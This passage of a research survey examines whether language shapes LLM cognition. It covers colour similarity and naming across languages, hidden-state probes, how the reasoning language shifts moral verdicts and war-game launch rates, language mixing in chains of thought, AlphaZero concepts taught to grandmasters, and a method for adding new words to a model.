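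A hex code specifies the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so a model could get some of this correlation by arithmetic. The navy paint in the earlier example, #00008B, has no red, no green and 139 out of a possible 255 units of blue. Marjieh and colleagues therefore replaced the codes with names such as "azure" and "amber", and the correlation fell only to 0.79. GPT-4 did about as well with names as with pictures of the colours, which gave a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was still 0.53 when the researchers gave GPT-4 only words that people associate with each colour.

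Two studies from 2026 looked for the same structure inside models. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four small models phrases such as "The description of the color given as #9B081A" and recorded the hidden state of the last token. In the early layers the colours were in no clear order. They then formed a circle much like the human colour wheel, most clearly in a version of Llama 3, before the circle broke up towards the output. The phrase contains no colour name, so the models must have derived the arrangement from the hex code.

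Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, used people's descriptions of colours instead of codes and found a much weaker match with CIELAB. In equal-sized samples of English descriptions, the best layers of five text-only models scored between 0.20 and 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Descriptions with a basic colour term, such as "bright red", scored three to four times as high as those without one. In three of the models the best layer was layer 0, where the model has only looked up its tokens. This suggests that much of the match comes from shared words, since "dark green" and "light green" both contain "green". Some descriptions were also poor guides to the colour. A person who read only "shark skin" might not picture the right shade either.

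Text therefore contains usable information about how colours relate to each other, even if a model doesn't keep that information intact up to its last layer. This weakens the limit view's prediction that models will lack distinctions people see but rarely write about, but it doesn't refute the prediction, because people write about colour a great deal.

### Naming colours in different languages

A model that represents the relations between colours well could still sort them into English categories in every language. To test this, Marjieh and colleagues had 103 British and 51 Russian participants name the 330 Munsell chips, choosing from 15 colour names in their own language. GPT-4 did the same task in both languages, with the colours given as hex codes.

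The researchers scored agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of sorting the same items into groups. It is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than by chance. GPT-4 scored 0.59 against the English speakers and 0.54 against the Russian speakers. For comparison, the English speakers scored about 0.74 against Americans who had named the chips in a laboratory. The table shows how many chips had each of four Russian names as their most common name.

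| Russian name | Russian speakers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| *siniy* (dark blue) | 29 | 18 |
| *goluboy* (light blue) | 26 | 33 |
| *fioletovyy* (violet) | 32 | 27 |
| *lilovyy* (lilac) | 18 | 20 |

GPT-4 divided the blues into light and dark, as Russian speakers do, and it divided the purples too. It used *goluboy* (light blue) for more chips than people did and *siniy* (dark blue) for fewer, so it may put the boundary at a darker shade, although the counts alone can't show where it falls. GPT-3.5, which was trained only on text, also distinguished light from dark blue, so a model can learn the distinction without images.

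The list of names made the task easier, because the Russian list already contained both words for blue and GPT-4 only had to choose the one that fitted. Niedermann, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Effect of Globalization on Color Perception*, removed this help by letting people and models answer with any single word. They recruited 2,280 people across 22 languages and asked GPT-4 to name each of the 330 chips 50 times in every language.

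GPT-4's colour systems also differed by language. Vietnamese speakers use *xanh* for both green and blue, and it was their most common name for 148 of the chips. It was GPT-4's most common name for 140 when the model answered in Vietnamese. Across languages, GPT-4 tended to use more colour terms where people used more, but the correlation was only 0.39, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with 25 groups of speakers.

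In most languages, GPT-4 also used more terms than people did, and rarer ones. In German it called 55 chips *türkis* (turquoise), which was not German speakers' most common choice for any chip. In English its names included "burgundy", "bronze" and "peach". Niedermann and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned mostly from written text and did not learn which words people would use in everyday conversation. This difference in style does not show whether GPT-4 distinguishes colours more finely than people do.

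Models given pictures of the chips have similar trouble. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed pictures of the 330 chips to six models that process both images and text. The models gave the expected English name for 83 to 100 per cent of the 111 chips that people name consistently. On the full set, they matched two mathematical models of human colour naming for 64 to 83 per cent of the chips.

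Gomez-Villa and colleagues also had models name 957 colours freely in ten languages and counted the terms that all the models used. They found 22 in Chinese and 21 in English, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in Italian, French and Portuguese. Yet Italian speakers in Niedermann and colleagues' data divided blue alone into three categories, *blu*, *azzurro* and *celeste*. Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, and one model with poor Italian can lower the count for the whole group. A small colour vocabulary in one language may therefore show only that a model knows that language badly, a problem the influence view also faces elsewhere.

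### What follows from using several systems

GPT-4 separates dark blue from light blue when prompted in Russian, and puts most greens and blues under one word when prompted in Vietnamese. It does both with the same weights, so its training has not tied it to the colour categories of a single language. Strong determinism therefore fails, at least for colour, whether the limit is supposed to come from the token vocabulary or the training mix.

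This inference requires only that GPT-4 can apply either system, not that it names colours exactly as people do. But it concerns naming, which is a weak test of how a model represents colours. Someone blind from birth could name every chip correctly in Russian if they had its hex code and a table matching codes to colour words. Their answers would follow the boundary between the two blues even though that boundary existed only in the table.

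Marjieh and colleagues accept that their results fit two explanations. GPT-4 might represent colours differently when it works in Russian, which would be a Whorfian effect, or it might use one colour space for all languages and attach different names to it. One of their checks slightly favours a common space. When they gave the colours as CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, GPT-4's similarity ratings still matched people's well, but its naming got worse. Its naming seems to depend on the hex codes, perhaps because so many web pages contain them, while its similarity ratings seem to depend on something more general.

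The researchers could have distinguished between the explanations by also running the similarity task in Russian. Niedermann and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 has "language-specific color representations", but naming data cannot establish this. They acknowledge that discrimination tests might give a different result.

### Blue words in the hidden states

Loyola and colleagues compared models' hidden states, rather than colour names, across ten languages, including Russian. For each language, they measured the distance between every pair of colours in a model's hidden states, then checked how similar the pattern of distances was in other languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the six models averaged between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0, falling to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer.

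Most of the studies of shared concepts found the opposite order, with translations becoming most alike in the middle layers. Shared words in colour descriptions may explain part of the difference. "Light blue" and "light green" share a word in English, and their translations share one in many other languages, so the distances can agree across languages before the model has computed anything. In the middle layers, agreement ranged from 0.13 in one version of Gemma 2 to 0.57 in Llama 3.1, too wide a range to support a general conclusion. The study did not test the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy*.

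The only direct comparison of Russian and English blue terms is thinkyswear's *The Shape of Blue*, a blog post by an unnamed independent researcher. The researcher took hidden states for the terms from Llama 3.1 and reports that light and dark blue separated perfectly in 26 of the model's 32 layers (81 per cent) in Russian, but in only 40 per cent of layers in English. The researcher takes this as evidence that each language warps the space of meanings.

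Spelling would explain it just as well. The Russian terms are built on either *goluboy* or *siniy*, so terms within each family share much of their spelling, while the English terms "light blue" and "dark blue" share the word "blue". One of the post's own results fits this explanation, since *svetlo-siniy*, literally "light dark-blue", grouped with the dark blues although it names a lighter shade. The post also doesn't give the number of terms, and a handful of points is easy to separate in a space with thousands of dimensions. A second post, thinkyswear's *russian blues*, concedes that this kind of geometry is only suggestive and that a Whorfian claim needs behavioural evidence.

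### Models that have read the colour research

GPT-4 was very probably trained on text about Russian's two words for blue, because the experiments on them are famous and any Russian dictionary for English speakers explains them. Its answers might therefore repeat what linguists have written about Russian speakers and reveal nothing about how the model handles colour.

This objection hardly matters for determinism, because a model that learned the distinction from a textbook still has it, just as an English speaker who learns it in a Russian class does. It is serious for the influence view, because a model could produce a Whorfian effect by imitating a textbook's description of one. The colour ratings that Marjieh and colleagues used for comparison were also already in print, so memorised data might explain some of GPT-4's success with colour. But they collected new human data on musical pitch,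 which no model could have seen, and GPT-4's correlation for pitch was 0.92. Memorised data therefore can't explain all of its success with sensory judgements.

Made-up words are a better safeguard. In *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 on a simulated chain of generations. They randomly assigned between 2 and 14 nonsense words to colours and showed a model a small sample of the pairs. The model then had to name all 330 colours with those words. They used a sample of its answers to teach the next generation, and each generation began with no memory of the earlier ones.

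The random systems gradually became orderly, moving towards the near-optimal efficiency of human colour vocabularies and coming to resemble the languages in the World Color Survey. Human volunteers had produced the same drift in an earlier experiment. The words were meaningless, so the models had no vocabulary to copy, and nobody had trained them to be efficient in this sense.

The format of the input could explain part of the result. The models received most colours as amounts of red, green and blue, and similar colours have similar numbers. A model that extends each nonsense word to nearby numbers will produce compact categories even if it has no representation of how colours look. However, Imel and Zaslavsky found that the models' category systems still did better than hypothetical variants of them, so closeness of numbers probably doesn't fully explain the result.

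Llama's chains ended in simpler systems than most human languages have, while Gemini's covered the full human range. The later conference version, *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, reports that only Gemini 2.0 covered this range and that other leading models settled on simple systems. It links Gemini's success to a stronger ability to learn from examples in a prompt, although Gemini had also learned from pictures as well as text. The range matters more than the efficiency for the question of whether language limits a model, because Gemini could learn colour systems of very different sizes from a few examples. That would be surprising if English had fixed its categories.

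### What a test of discrimination would need

None of these studies repeats the human experiments on telling colours apart. The matching task that Winawer and colleagues gave Russian speakers would be useless with hex codes, because a model could find the identical square by comparing characters. Kay and Kempton's task with three chips would work better. Suppose a model is given hex codes for a light, a middle and a dark blue, equally spaced to the human eye, with the Russian boundary between the middle one and the dark one. The model must choose whether the light or the dark blue is closer to the middle one. If Russian influences the comparison, the model should choose the light blue more often when the question is in Russian than when it is in English.

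A model's poor Russian could also change its answers, so the experimenters would need a second set of colours around the boundary between green and blue. Both languages mark that boundary, so the two versions of the question should give the same result there. The experimenters would also have to run the test with and without a chain of thought, because a model could write "*siniy*" in its reasoning and then rely on the word. Steven Pinker suspected the people in the human experiments of using this kind of naming strategy.

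For the hidden states, a study of numbers offers a template. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, examined how six models represent numerals on either side of a change in the number of digits, such as 99 and 100. A formula with an extra distance for crossing the boundary fitted the hidden states better than smooth distance alone, in every model. The same idea applied to colour would be

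$$d(x,y) \approx a\,\Delta(x,y) + b\,B(x,y).$$

$d$ is the distance between the hidden states for colours $x$ and $y$, and $\Delta$ is how different they look to people. $B$ is 1 if Russian gives them different names and 0 otherwise. The experimenters would estimate $b$ once with Russian prompts and once with English ones. If $b$ is the same in both, the model has one colour space with two sets of names. A larger $b$ in Russian would mean that prompting in Russian moves colours with different Russian names further apart in that space.

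In Cacioli's results, Llama, Mistral and Phi showed the extra distance but could not report which category a number belonged to, so a break in how the input is written is enough to produce what looks like a category. Hex codes have such breaks. For example, the step from 7F to 80 changes both characters but adds only one unit of colour. A clean test would therefore repeat every comparison in several notations.

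To rule out the influence of published research, the experimenters could train copies of a text-only model on two nonsense words for blue, with the boundary between the words at a different, randomly chosen shade in each copy. No paper describes those boundaries, so any improvement in telling colours apart at the boundary would have to come from learning the words. The experimenters could then delete the hidden-state patterns for the two words while the model compares colours, much as rehearsing digits kept people's verbal system busy. If the improvement disappeared, it would depend on the words being active during the comparison. If it remained, learning the words would have changed how the model represents the colours.

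## Whether changing the reasoning language changes the answer

The study in which GPT-4 named colours in Russian and Vietnamese changed the language of the whole prompt. If an answer changes as a result, the cause could be the language of the question or the language of the reasoning, and only the second resembles a person thinking in Russian. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the exact wording of the question and change only the language of the chain of thought.

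### Fixing the reasoning language

Simply telling a model to reason in a particular language often doesn't work. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told six open models to think in one of 11 languages. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, complied on only 46 per cent of problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. It nearly always thought in English when told to think in French, and mostly in Chinese when told to think in Japanese.

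Starting the chain of thought for the model works much better. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought after a special marker, and an experimenter can insert a few words in the target language straight after it. The model usually continues in the same language. When Qi and colleagues inserted a translation of "By request, I will start thinking in", followed by the name of the language, compliance on AIME rose to 98 per cent. A stricter method is to block every token that belongs to another language. Training the model to reason in the target language takes the most resources.

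With two languages, there are four combinations of question language and reasoning language. Researchers can measure the effect of each on the answer by changing it while keeping the other fixed. Most multilingual tests use only the two combinations in which the languages match, so they cannot separate the two effects.

### Moral verdicts

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, tested nine reasoning models on moral dilemmas. They took 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted 1,048 more from a Chinese test set. Each model judged every story in an English and a Chinese version, and for each version was told to reason once in English and once in Chinese.

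For a given model, let $Y(s,r)$ be the percentage of narrators it finds in the wrong when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning is in language $r$. With $E$ for English and $C$ for Chinese, the effect of the reasoning language is

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|Y(E,C)-Y(E,E)| + |Y(C,C)-Y(C,E)|\big).$$

The effect of the story's language is measured the same way, by changing that language and holding the reasoning language fixed. On the Reddit stories, changing the reasoning language moved the verdict rate by 7.16 percentage points on average, and changing the story's language moved it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 6.88 and 3.34. Models were generally more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. The effect varied widely between models, from more than 20 points for Baidu's Ernie to less than 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.

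These figures measure how severe a model is overall. Changing the reasoning language affects that severity about twice as much as changing the story's language, but it doesn't reverse more individual verdicts. On the Reddit stories, changing either language reversed about 18 per cent of verdicts. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed 16 per cent, and changing the reasoning language reversed 13 per cent. The story's language has less effect on overall severity because the reversals it caused were more evenly split between harsher and more lenient verdicts, so they cancelled out more completely.

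Li, Kang and De Bie also estimated how much each moral consideration, such as harm or loyalty, counted towards a model's verdicts. The considerations ranked in much the same order whether everything was in English or in Chinese, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models seem to have applied the same priorities, but less strictly.

A war game produced a much larger effect. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, a model advises a nuclear-armed country that is already beating an opponent without nuclear weapons. The model chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 30 runs for each combination.

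| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

With the English prompt, reasoning in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 to 37 per cent. Changing only the prompt's language cut them to 80 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. When the English prompt did not mention a reasoning language, Claude launched in 40 per cent of runs, so telling it to reason in English more than doubled the rate.

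Touchent ran the crossed design on only one model and one scenario. In a wider test that translated the whole prompt, five of nine models showed no effect of Japanese, four of them because they launched almost every time in any language. Language seems to have changed decisions only where the model's choice already varied between runs.

Without the extra instruction, Claude brought up moral considerations in 13 of 30 English runs. It launched in only one of those 13, compared with 11 of the other 17. In Japanese, it brought up moral considerations in 80 per cent of runs. Reasoning in English therefore made the moral objection less likely but still possible, which is what the influence view predicts.

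### Variety

A verdict has few possible values, so comparing verdicts can show little about whether the reasoning language also changes the range of ideas a model produces. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* tests this with open-ended questions and 15 reasoning languages. The researchers started the reasoning with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking", and started the final answer with an English phrase so that all the answers would be in English. They asked each of four models 100 questions, 15 times per question, and used a separate model to judge which answers really differed. The table gives the number of different answers as a percentage of all answers.

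| Model | English | Chinese | Norwegian | Hebrew | A different language each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 29.0 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.6 | 36.9 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 | 43.4 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 38.3 | 41.3 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 52.1 |

Qwen3-8B gives about four different answers in 15 when it reasons in English and about six when it reasons in Hebrew. GPT-4o-mini scored the quality of the answers out of 100, and the scores fell by only one or two points on average.

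The study presents this as a benefit of languages that organise concepts differently, but the ranking of the languages is odd for a Whorfian effect. In all four models, Norwegian added more variety than Chinese, even though Norwegian is closely related to English and Chinese is not. The models come from Chinese developers and were probably trained on far more Chinese than Norwegian. A model's next-word predictions may be less certain in a language it was trained on less, and that alone would make its answers more varied. Raising the randomness setting has a similar effect. Qwen3-8B's answers were about as varied with English reasoning at a setting of 2.0 as with mixed languages at 1.0.

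The results on values are harder to attribute to randomness. On multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, the spread of Qwen3-8B's answers across the options scored 40 out of 100 when it reasoned in English and 59 when the reasoning language varied. Increasing randomness instead gave a score of 39. In a DeepSeek model, more randomness raised the score by 8 points, but varying the language raised it by 21.

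### Accuracy

Forcing a model to reason in the user's language usually makes it less accurate on hard problems. When Qi and colleagues used their inserted phrase on the 32-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 26 to 17 per cent on AIME and from 40 to 33 per cent on graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy on school mathematics rose from 70 to 72 per cent, so the model could reason in other languages on easy problems. *Language Matters* (2025) also finds an advantage for English, most pronounced in smaller models.

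Reasoning in English can also introduce errors. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) finds that models sometimes mistranslate a question when they start reasoning in English, and that they would probably have avoided these errors by staying in the original language. Translating both Russian *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue) as "blue" would be an error of this kind.

*MazeEval* (Einarsson, 2025) tested eight models on a less verbal task, navigating mazes. Each model received its coordinates, the goal's position and the distance to the wall in each direction, in English or Icelandic. The mazes were identical in both languages. Claude Sonnet 4 solved mazes of up to 12 by 12 cells in English but only 8 by 8 in Icelandic, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 11 by 11 to 8 by 8. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 8 by 8 in both languages.

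Einarsson concludes that models' spatial reasoning comes from linguistic patterns rather than from anything independent of language. But OpenAI's o3, one of the eight models, is a clear exception. It solved a 30-by-30 maze in both languages and failed a 40-by-40 maze in both. The experiment also translated the whole prompt, so the weaker models may have had trouble reading the Icelandic instructions rather than reasoning.

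### Facts that a model recalls in only one language

A model can store a fact and still fail to give it when asked in some languages, as with Llama 2 and the capital of Canada. *PolyFact* (2026) cites studies suggesting that problems with retrieval, rather than missing knowledge, can cause such failures. If so, reasoning in another language might recover the fact.

Kang and Kim (2025) tested this in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, under an explicitly Whorfian heading. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite correctly answered 71.7 per cent of questions about Chinese facts when they were asked in Chinese, and 61.2 per cent when they were translated into English. Telling the model to think in Chinese and answer in English raised the English score to 64.4 per cent, closing less than a third of the gap. The instruction helped even less with questions about Korean facts. Some of the original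 gap may come from the machine translation of the questions, which changing the reasoning language could not fix.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, found larger gains and separated the effect of switching language from the effect of reasoning at all. One of their test sets contains facts about things that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. Compared with answering directly, reasoning in the language of the question improved accuracy on these facts by 6 percentage points, and reasoning in English improved it by 9. Accuracy improved by 15 points when the model first considered where the fact came from and then chose a language.

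That last method changes more than the language, because deciding that a question is about Japan already narrows down the answers. The English figures don't have this problem. On a second set of questions, about facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, reasoning in English gained 12 points and reasoning in the question's language gained 7, so part of the benefit does come from switching languages.

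Of all the effects of reasoning language, this one comes closest to a limit, because the model fails to produce a fact it has learned. But the missing fact is a name or a date, and the model can still interpret the question correctly, so this is not the kind of failure that determinism predicts.

### Models that mix languages

Some models switch languages in the middle of a chain of thought without being told to. DeepSeek-R1 became the best-known example in January 2025. Its developers had used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Reasoning that mixes languages can still lead to a correct answer.

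The developers added a reward for keeping to one language because people found mixed reasoning hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of this reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. The reward kept the mixing under control, with about the same mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied language switching in QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese model trained in a similar way. The model switched language at least once in 77 per cent of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese, but in under 1 per cent when the same problems were in English. An earlier model from the same family, trained without that kind of reinforcement learning, switched in 9 per cent of its answers to the Chinese versions.

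Some of the switches look like a bilingual person choosing the handier word. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined". One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless" and another can mean "not yet defined", and each takes two tokens where the English word takes one. Other switches were to technical terms or stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes the model switched entirely to English when it was stuck, and often it still failed to solve the problem.

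To test whether switching to English helps, Li, Xin and colleagues blocked all English words while the model worked on Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, but improved on fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. Blocking is a crude intervention because it makes the model use a less likely word wherever it was about to write English. Even so, the exam result shows that blocking does not always do harm. Switching to English seems to help the model on some problems but not others.

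Later work offers only modest evidence that mixing languages helps. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) examined more than 80,000 chains of thought and found that accurate switches were associated with correct answers and very frequent switches with wrong ones. *x1* (2026) reports a net gain of 0.26 per cent where mixing increased. Both findings are correlations, and a model may switch more often because a problem is hard.

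Kwon, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating the Language Shell*, came closer to a fair comparison by controlling the content of the reasoning. They took about 7,200 worked solutions in English and made two more versions of each, one translated and one in English with key terms in the target language. They then trained separate copies of two small models on each version. On the harder Korean problems, the copy of Qwen trained on the mixed solutions scored 40.8 per cent, against 35.2 for the copy trained on English and 25.6 for the one trained on Korean. But the mixed-trained copy reasoned almost entirely in English when it solved those problems, with only 1 per cent of its prose in Korean. For the other model, Gemma, there was no clear difference between the three versions in any language tested.

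### Language or something that comes with it

A Whorfian explanation needs the language itself to cause the change. In most of these experiments, other things change along with it.

The main alternative explanation for differences in accuracy is how much training the model has had in each language. In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Jinnai (2026) rewarded the model Qwen-3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, but after 15,000 training steps it still did so in only 3 per cent of samples. A version that was first trained on a large amount of extra Japanese text learned to do so every time within a few hundred steps.

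Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, trained two copies of the same model for each of five languages. Both copies were trained on the same questions and answers, but one reasoned in the language of the question and the other in English. The copies that reasoned in English scored only 1.9 to 3.5 points higher on average. On AIME the gap was 5 to 7 points for French, German, Spanish and Chinese, and 12 for Swahili. An earlier study with far less training data found an AIME gap of about 17 points for French.

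They then replaced the middle layers of the French reasoner with those of a model trained entirely in English. The hybrid still reasoned in French, yet the swap closed more than 80 per cent of the remaining gap, which suggests that the French language was not what held the first model back. The swap did the same for German, but closed only 60 per cent of the gap for Swahili and 27 per cent for Chinese.

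Poor understanding of the question explains far more of the low scores in Swahili than the reasoning language does. A model trained only in English scored 38 per cent on Swahili questions, while a copy trained on Swahili questions scored 71 per cent. Both reasoned in English, so almost all of that difference comes from learning to read and answer in Swahili. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) likewise treats understanding the question as a separate stage that can fail before reasoning starts.

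Tokenization is another possible cause. When a tokenizer splits a language's words into many pieces, the same argument takes more tokens, and the model may run out of space or lose track. This can't account for the part of the gap that the layer swap closed, because the hybrid model used the same tokens as before. Length could still have affected the moral results, but there the possible problem is reasoning that was too short. Chinese reasoning had only about a quarter as many characters as English reasoning, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Chinese packs more meaning into each character, but the models may also have deliberated less in Chinese.

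Cultural content is the most serious rival explanation for the moral and nuclear results. Touchent suggests that models reasoning in Japanese draw on how Japanese people write about nuclear weapons. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, that marks a person, a piano or a tree as having been through an atomic bombing, and English has no equivalent. Two findings count against the prefix being a major cause, even though this looks like a textbook Whorfian case. None of the models mentioned Hiroshima or the survivors in its reasoning, and Claude Sonnet's launches in the same scenario also fell to zero when the whole prompt was in French, which has no such prefix.

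If Japanese texts about nuclear war stress its victims, a model will learn that emphasis from what the writers thought, whatever the grammar of Japanese. The influence view, as set out earlier, counts this as an effect of the reasoning language. Whorf's own claim was about grammar, so testing it would require a different experiment. Researchers could teach a model Japanese only from translations of English texts, so that it learned the grammar and vocabulary but as little as possible of what Japanese writers say. If reasoning in Japanese still made that model more reluctant to launch nuclear weapons, the language itself would be a more likely cause.

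Reasoning in a language does not always improve a model's performance on tasks about the associated culture. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites work in which reasoning in the user's language helped on culturally grounded tasks, but Jinnai's Japanese reasoner scored 86.7 per cent on a test of everyday Japanese morality, compared with 88.3 per cent for the model it was built from. The reasoner was trained mostly on mathematics and code, which may have weakened its social judgement.

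Discarding the runs in which a model ignored the instruction to reason in a given language can bias the comparison. If a model told to reason in Swahili slips back into English whenever a problem is hard, the remaining runs will mostly be easy problems, and Swahili will look better than it is. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study, therefore compares all runs by the language the experimenter assigned, whatever language the model used.

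Li, Kang and De Bie instead split their nine models by how well they complied. In the six that complied more than 90 per cent of the time, the reasoning language still had the larger effect, but the margin shrank to 5.17 points against 3.54. In the other three it was 10.71 against 3.13. Strangely, the effect was larger in the models that followed the instruction less. This is probably because the instruction also assigned a persona, telling the model "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". A model might take on that character's opinions whichever language it wrote in.

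In a follow-up with 30 stories, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. Ernie's reversed verdicts fell from 50 to 37 per cent, Qwen's from 29 to 25 per cent and Claude's from 12 to 8 per cent. With so few stories, the changes for Qwen and Claude amount to about one verdict each. The results suggest that role-play does not fully explain the reversals, but the sample is too small to estimate how much it leaves unexplained.

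The moral shift holds up best. It persists in models that follow the instruction, and it reappears when the stories are translated by Google Translate instead of language models. Its size is uncertain, and cultural content could account for all of it. The gain in factual recall also holds up, as an effect on access to knowledge. Most of the accuracy gap disappears with equal training, and unequal knowledge of the languages could explain much of the extra variety.

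### Comparison with thinking for speaking

These effects resemble Dan Slobin's "thinking for speaking" more than determinism. The same model, with the same weights, is stricter when it reasons in English and more lenient when it reasons in Chinese, and the next run can reverse this. Li, Kang and De Bie cite experiments showing a similar effect in bilingual people, who judged moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language, often accepting more harm to a few for the benefit of many. But the human effect depends on the language being foreign, and it is unclear what would count as foreign for a model trained on dozens of languages.

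The comparison does not hold for how long the effect lasts. Slobin expected it to fade quickly, but a model's Japanese reasoning stays in its input and can still affect an answer it gives in English or as a bare number from 0 to 10.

It is uncertain how much of the language's effect on the verdict passes through the written words. Li, Kang and De Bie compared English and Chinese reasoning about the same story and found that the verdicts differed in 19 per cent of pairs. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar reasoning, the verdicts still differed in 14 per cent. The figure fell to 3 per cent only for pairs whose final explanations were also very similar, which is to be expected because explanations of opposite verdicts are bound to differ. Either the measure of similarity misses what matters in the reasoning, or the language also affects the verdict by some other route.

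These experiments can detect only effects that change with the reasoning language, so they would miss any effect of training mostly on English that persists whichever language the model reasons in. The hidden-state evidence does not rule out such an effect.

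## Whether a model can report a concept it has no word for

Changing the reasoning language can help a model report a distinction only if one of the languages has words for it. If the beyond-words view is right, a model might use a concept that no human language has a word for and be unable to tell anyone about it.

A model can fail to report a concept for reasons other than a missing word. It may be unable to connect its hidden state with a suitable word that exists, or it may write a fluent but wrong description. Only a missing word is a limit set by language, so researchers have to rule out the other causes before they blame vocabulary.

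### Chess concepts taught without words

The best evidence that a machine can have concepts people lack comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, which chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a list of numbers $v$, standing for a concept, such that

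$$v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{at every step } t.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is AlphaZero's hidden state after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is its hidden state at the same point in a worse one. If the inequality holds throughout, $v$ may represent something the better plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also kept as many entries of $v$ at zero as possible, to leave out irrelevant information.

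To find concepts that could be taught, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate, then checked whether it chose the full version's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct $v$ more accurately from AlphaZero's hidden states for its own games than from its hidden states for human games. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

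Four grandmasters tried to learn the surviving concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The lessons consisted only of moves, without names or definitions for the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
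|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four improved, but the percentages are based on very few puzzles, as the last column shows. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and there was no comparison group that studied ordinary positions. The study is good evidence that experts can follow AlphaZero's ideas, but weaker evidence of how much they learned.

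The grandmasters could also talk about these ideas in ordinary chess language. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn into advancing. The pawn's new position weakens Black's king, which later makes a queen sacrifice work. One grandmaster explained that the pawn "serves as a hook" for an attack. Chess players already have words for bishops, provoked pawns and sacrifices, but the combination seemed new, as did the priority AlphaZero gave it over principles that human players rarely break.

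This partly supports the objection that existing words are enough. The grandmasters saw the moves before they described them, and nobody tested whether the description alone would have taught them as much. Schut and colleagues accept that such concepts may need new language, and say they avoided the problem by relying on the players' ability to generalise from examples. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also found many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without any human games.

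### Adding a word to a language model

AlphaZero has no language, so researchers had to extract its concepts from outside. A language model can answer questions about what it has learned. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how well one does this, following up the argument that people need new words to talk about AI. Their method has five steps:

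1. Freeze all the weights of an existing model. They used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google.
2. Add a new token to the model's list, and copy its row of numbers from an unrelated word as a starting point.
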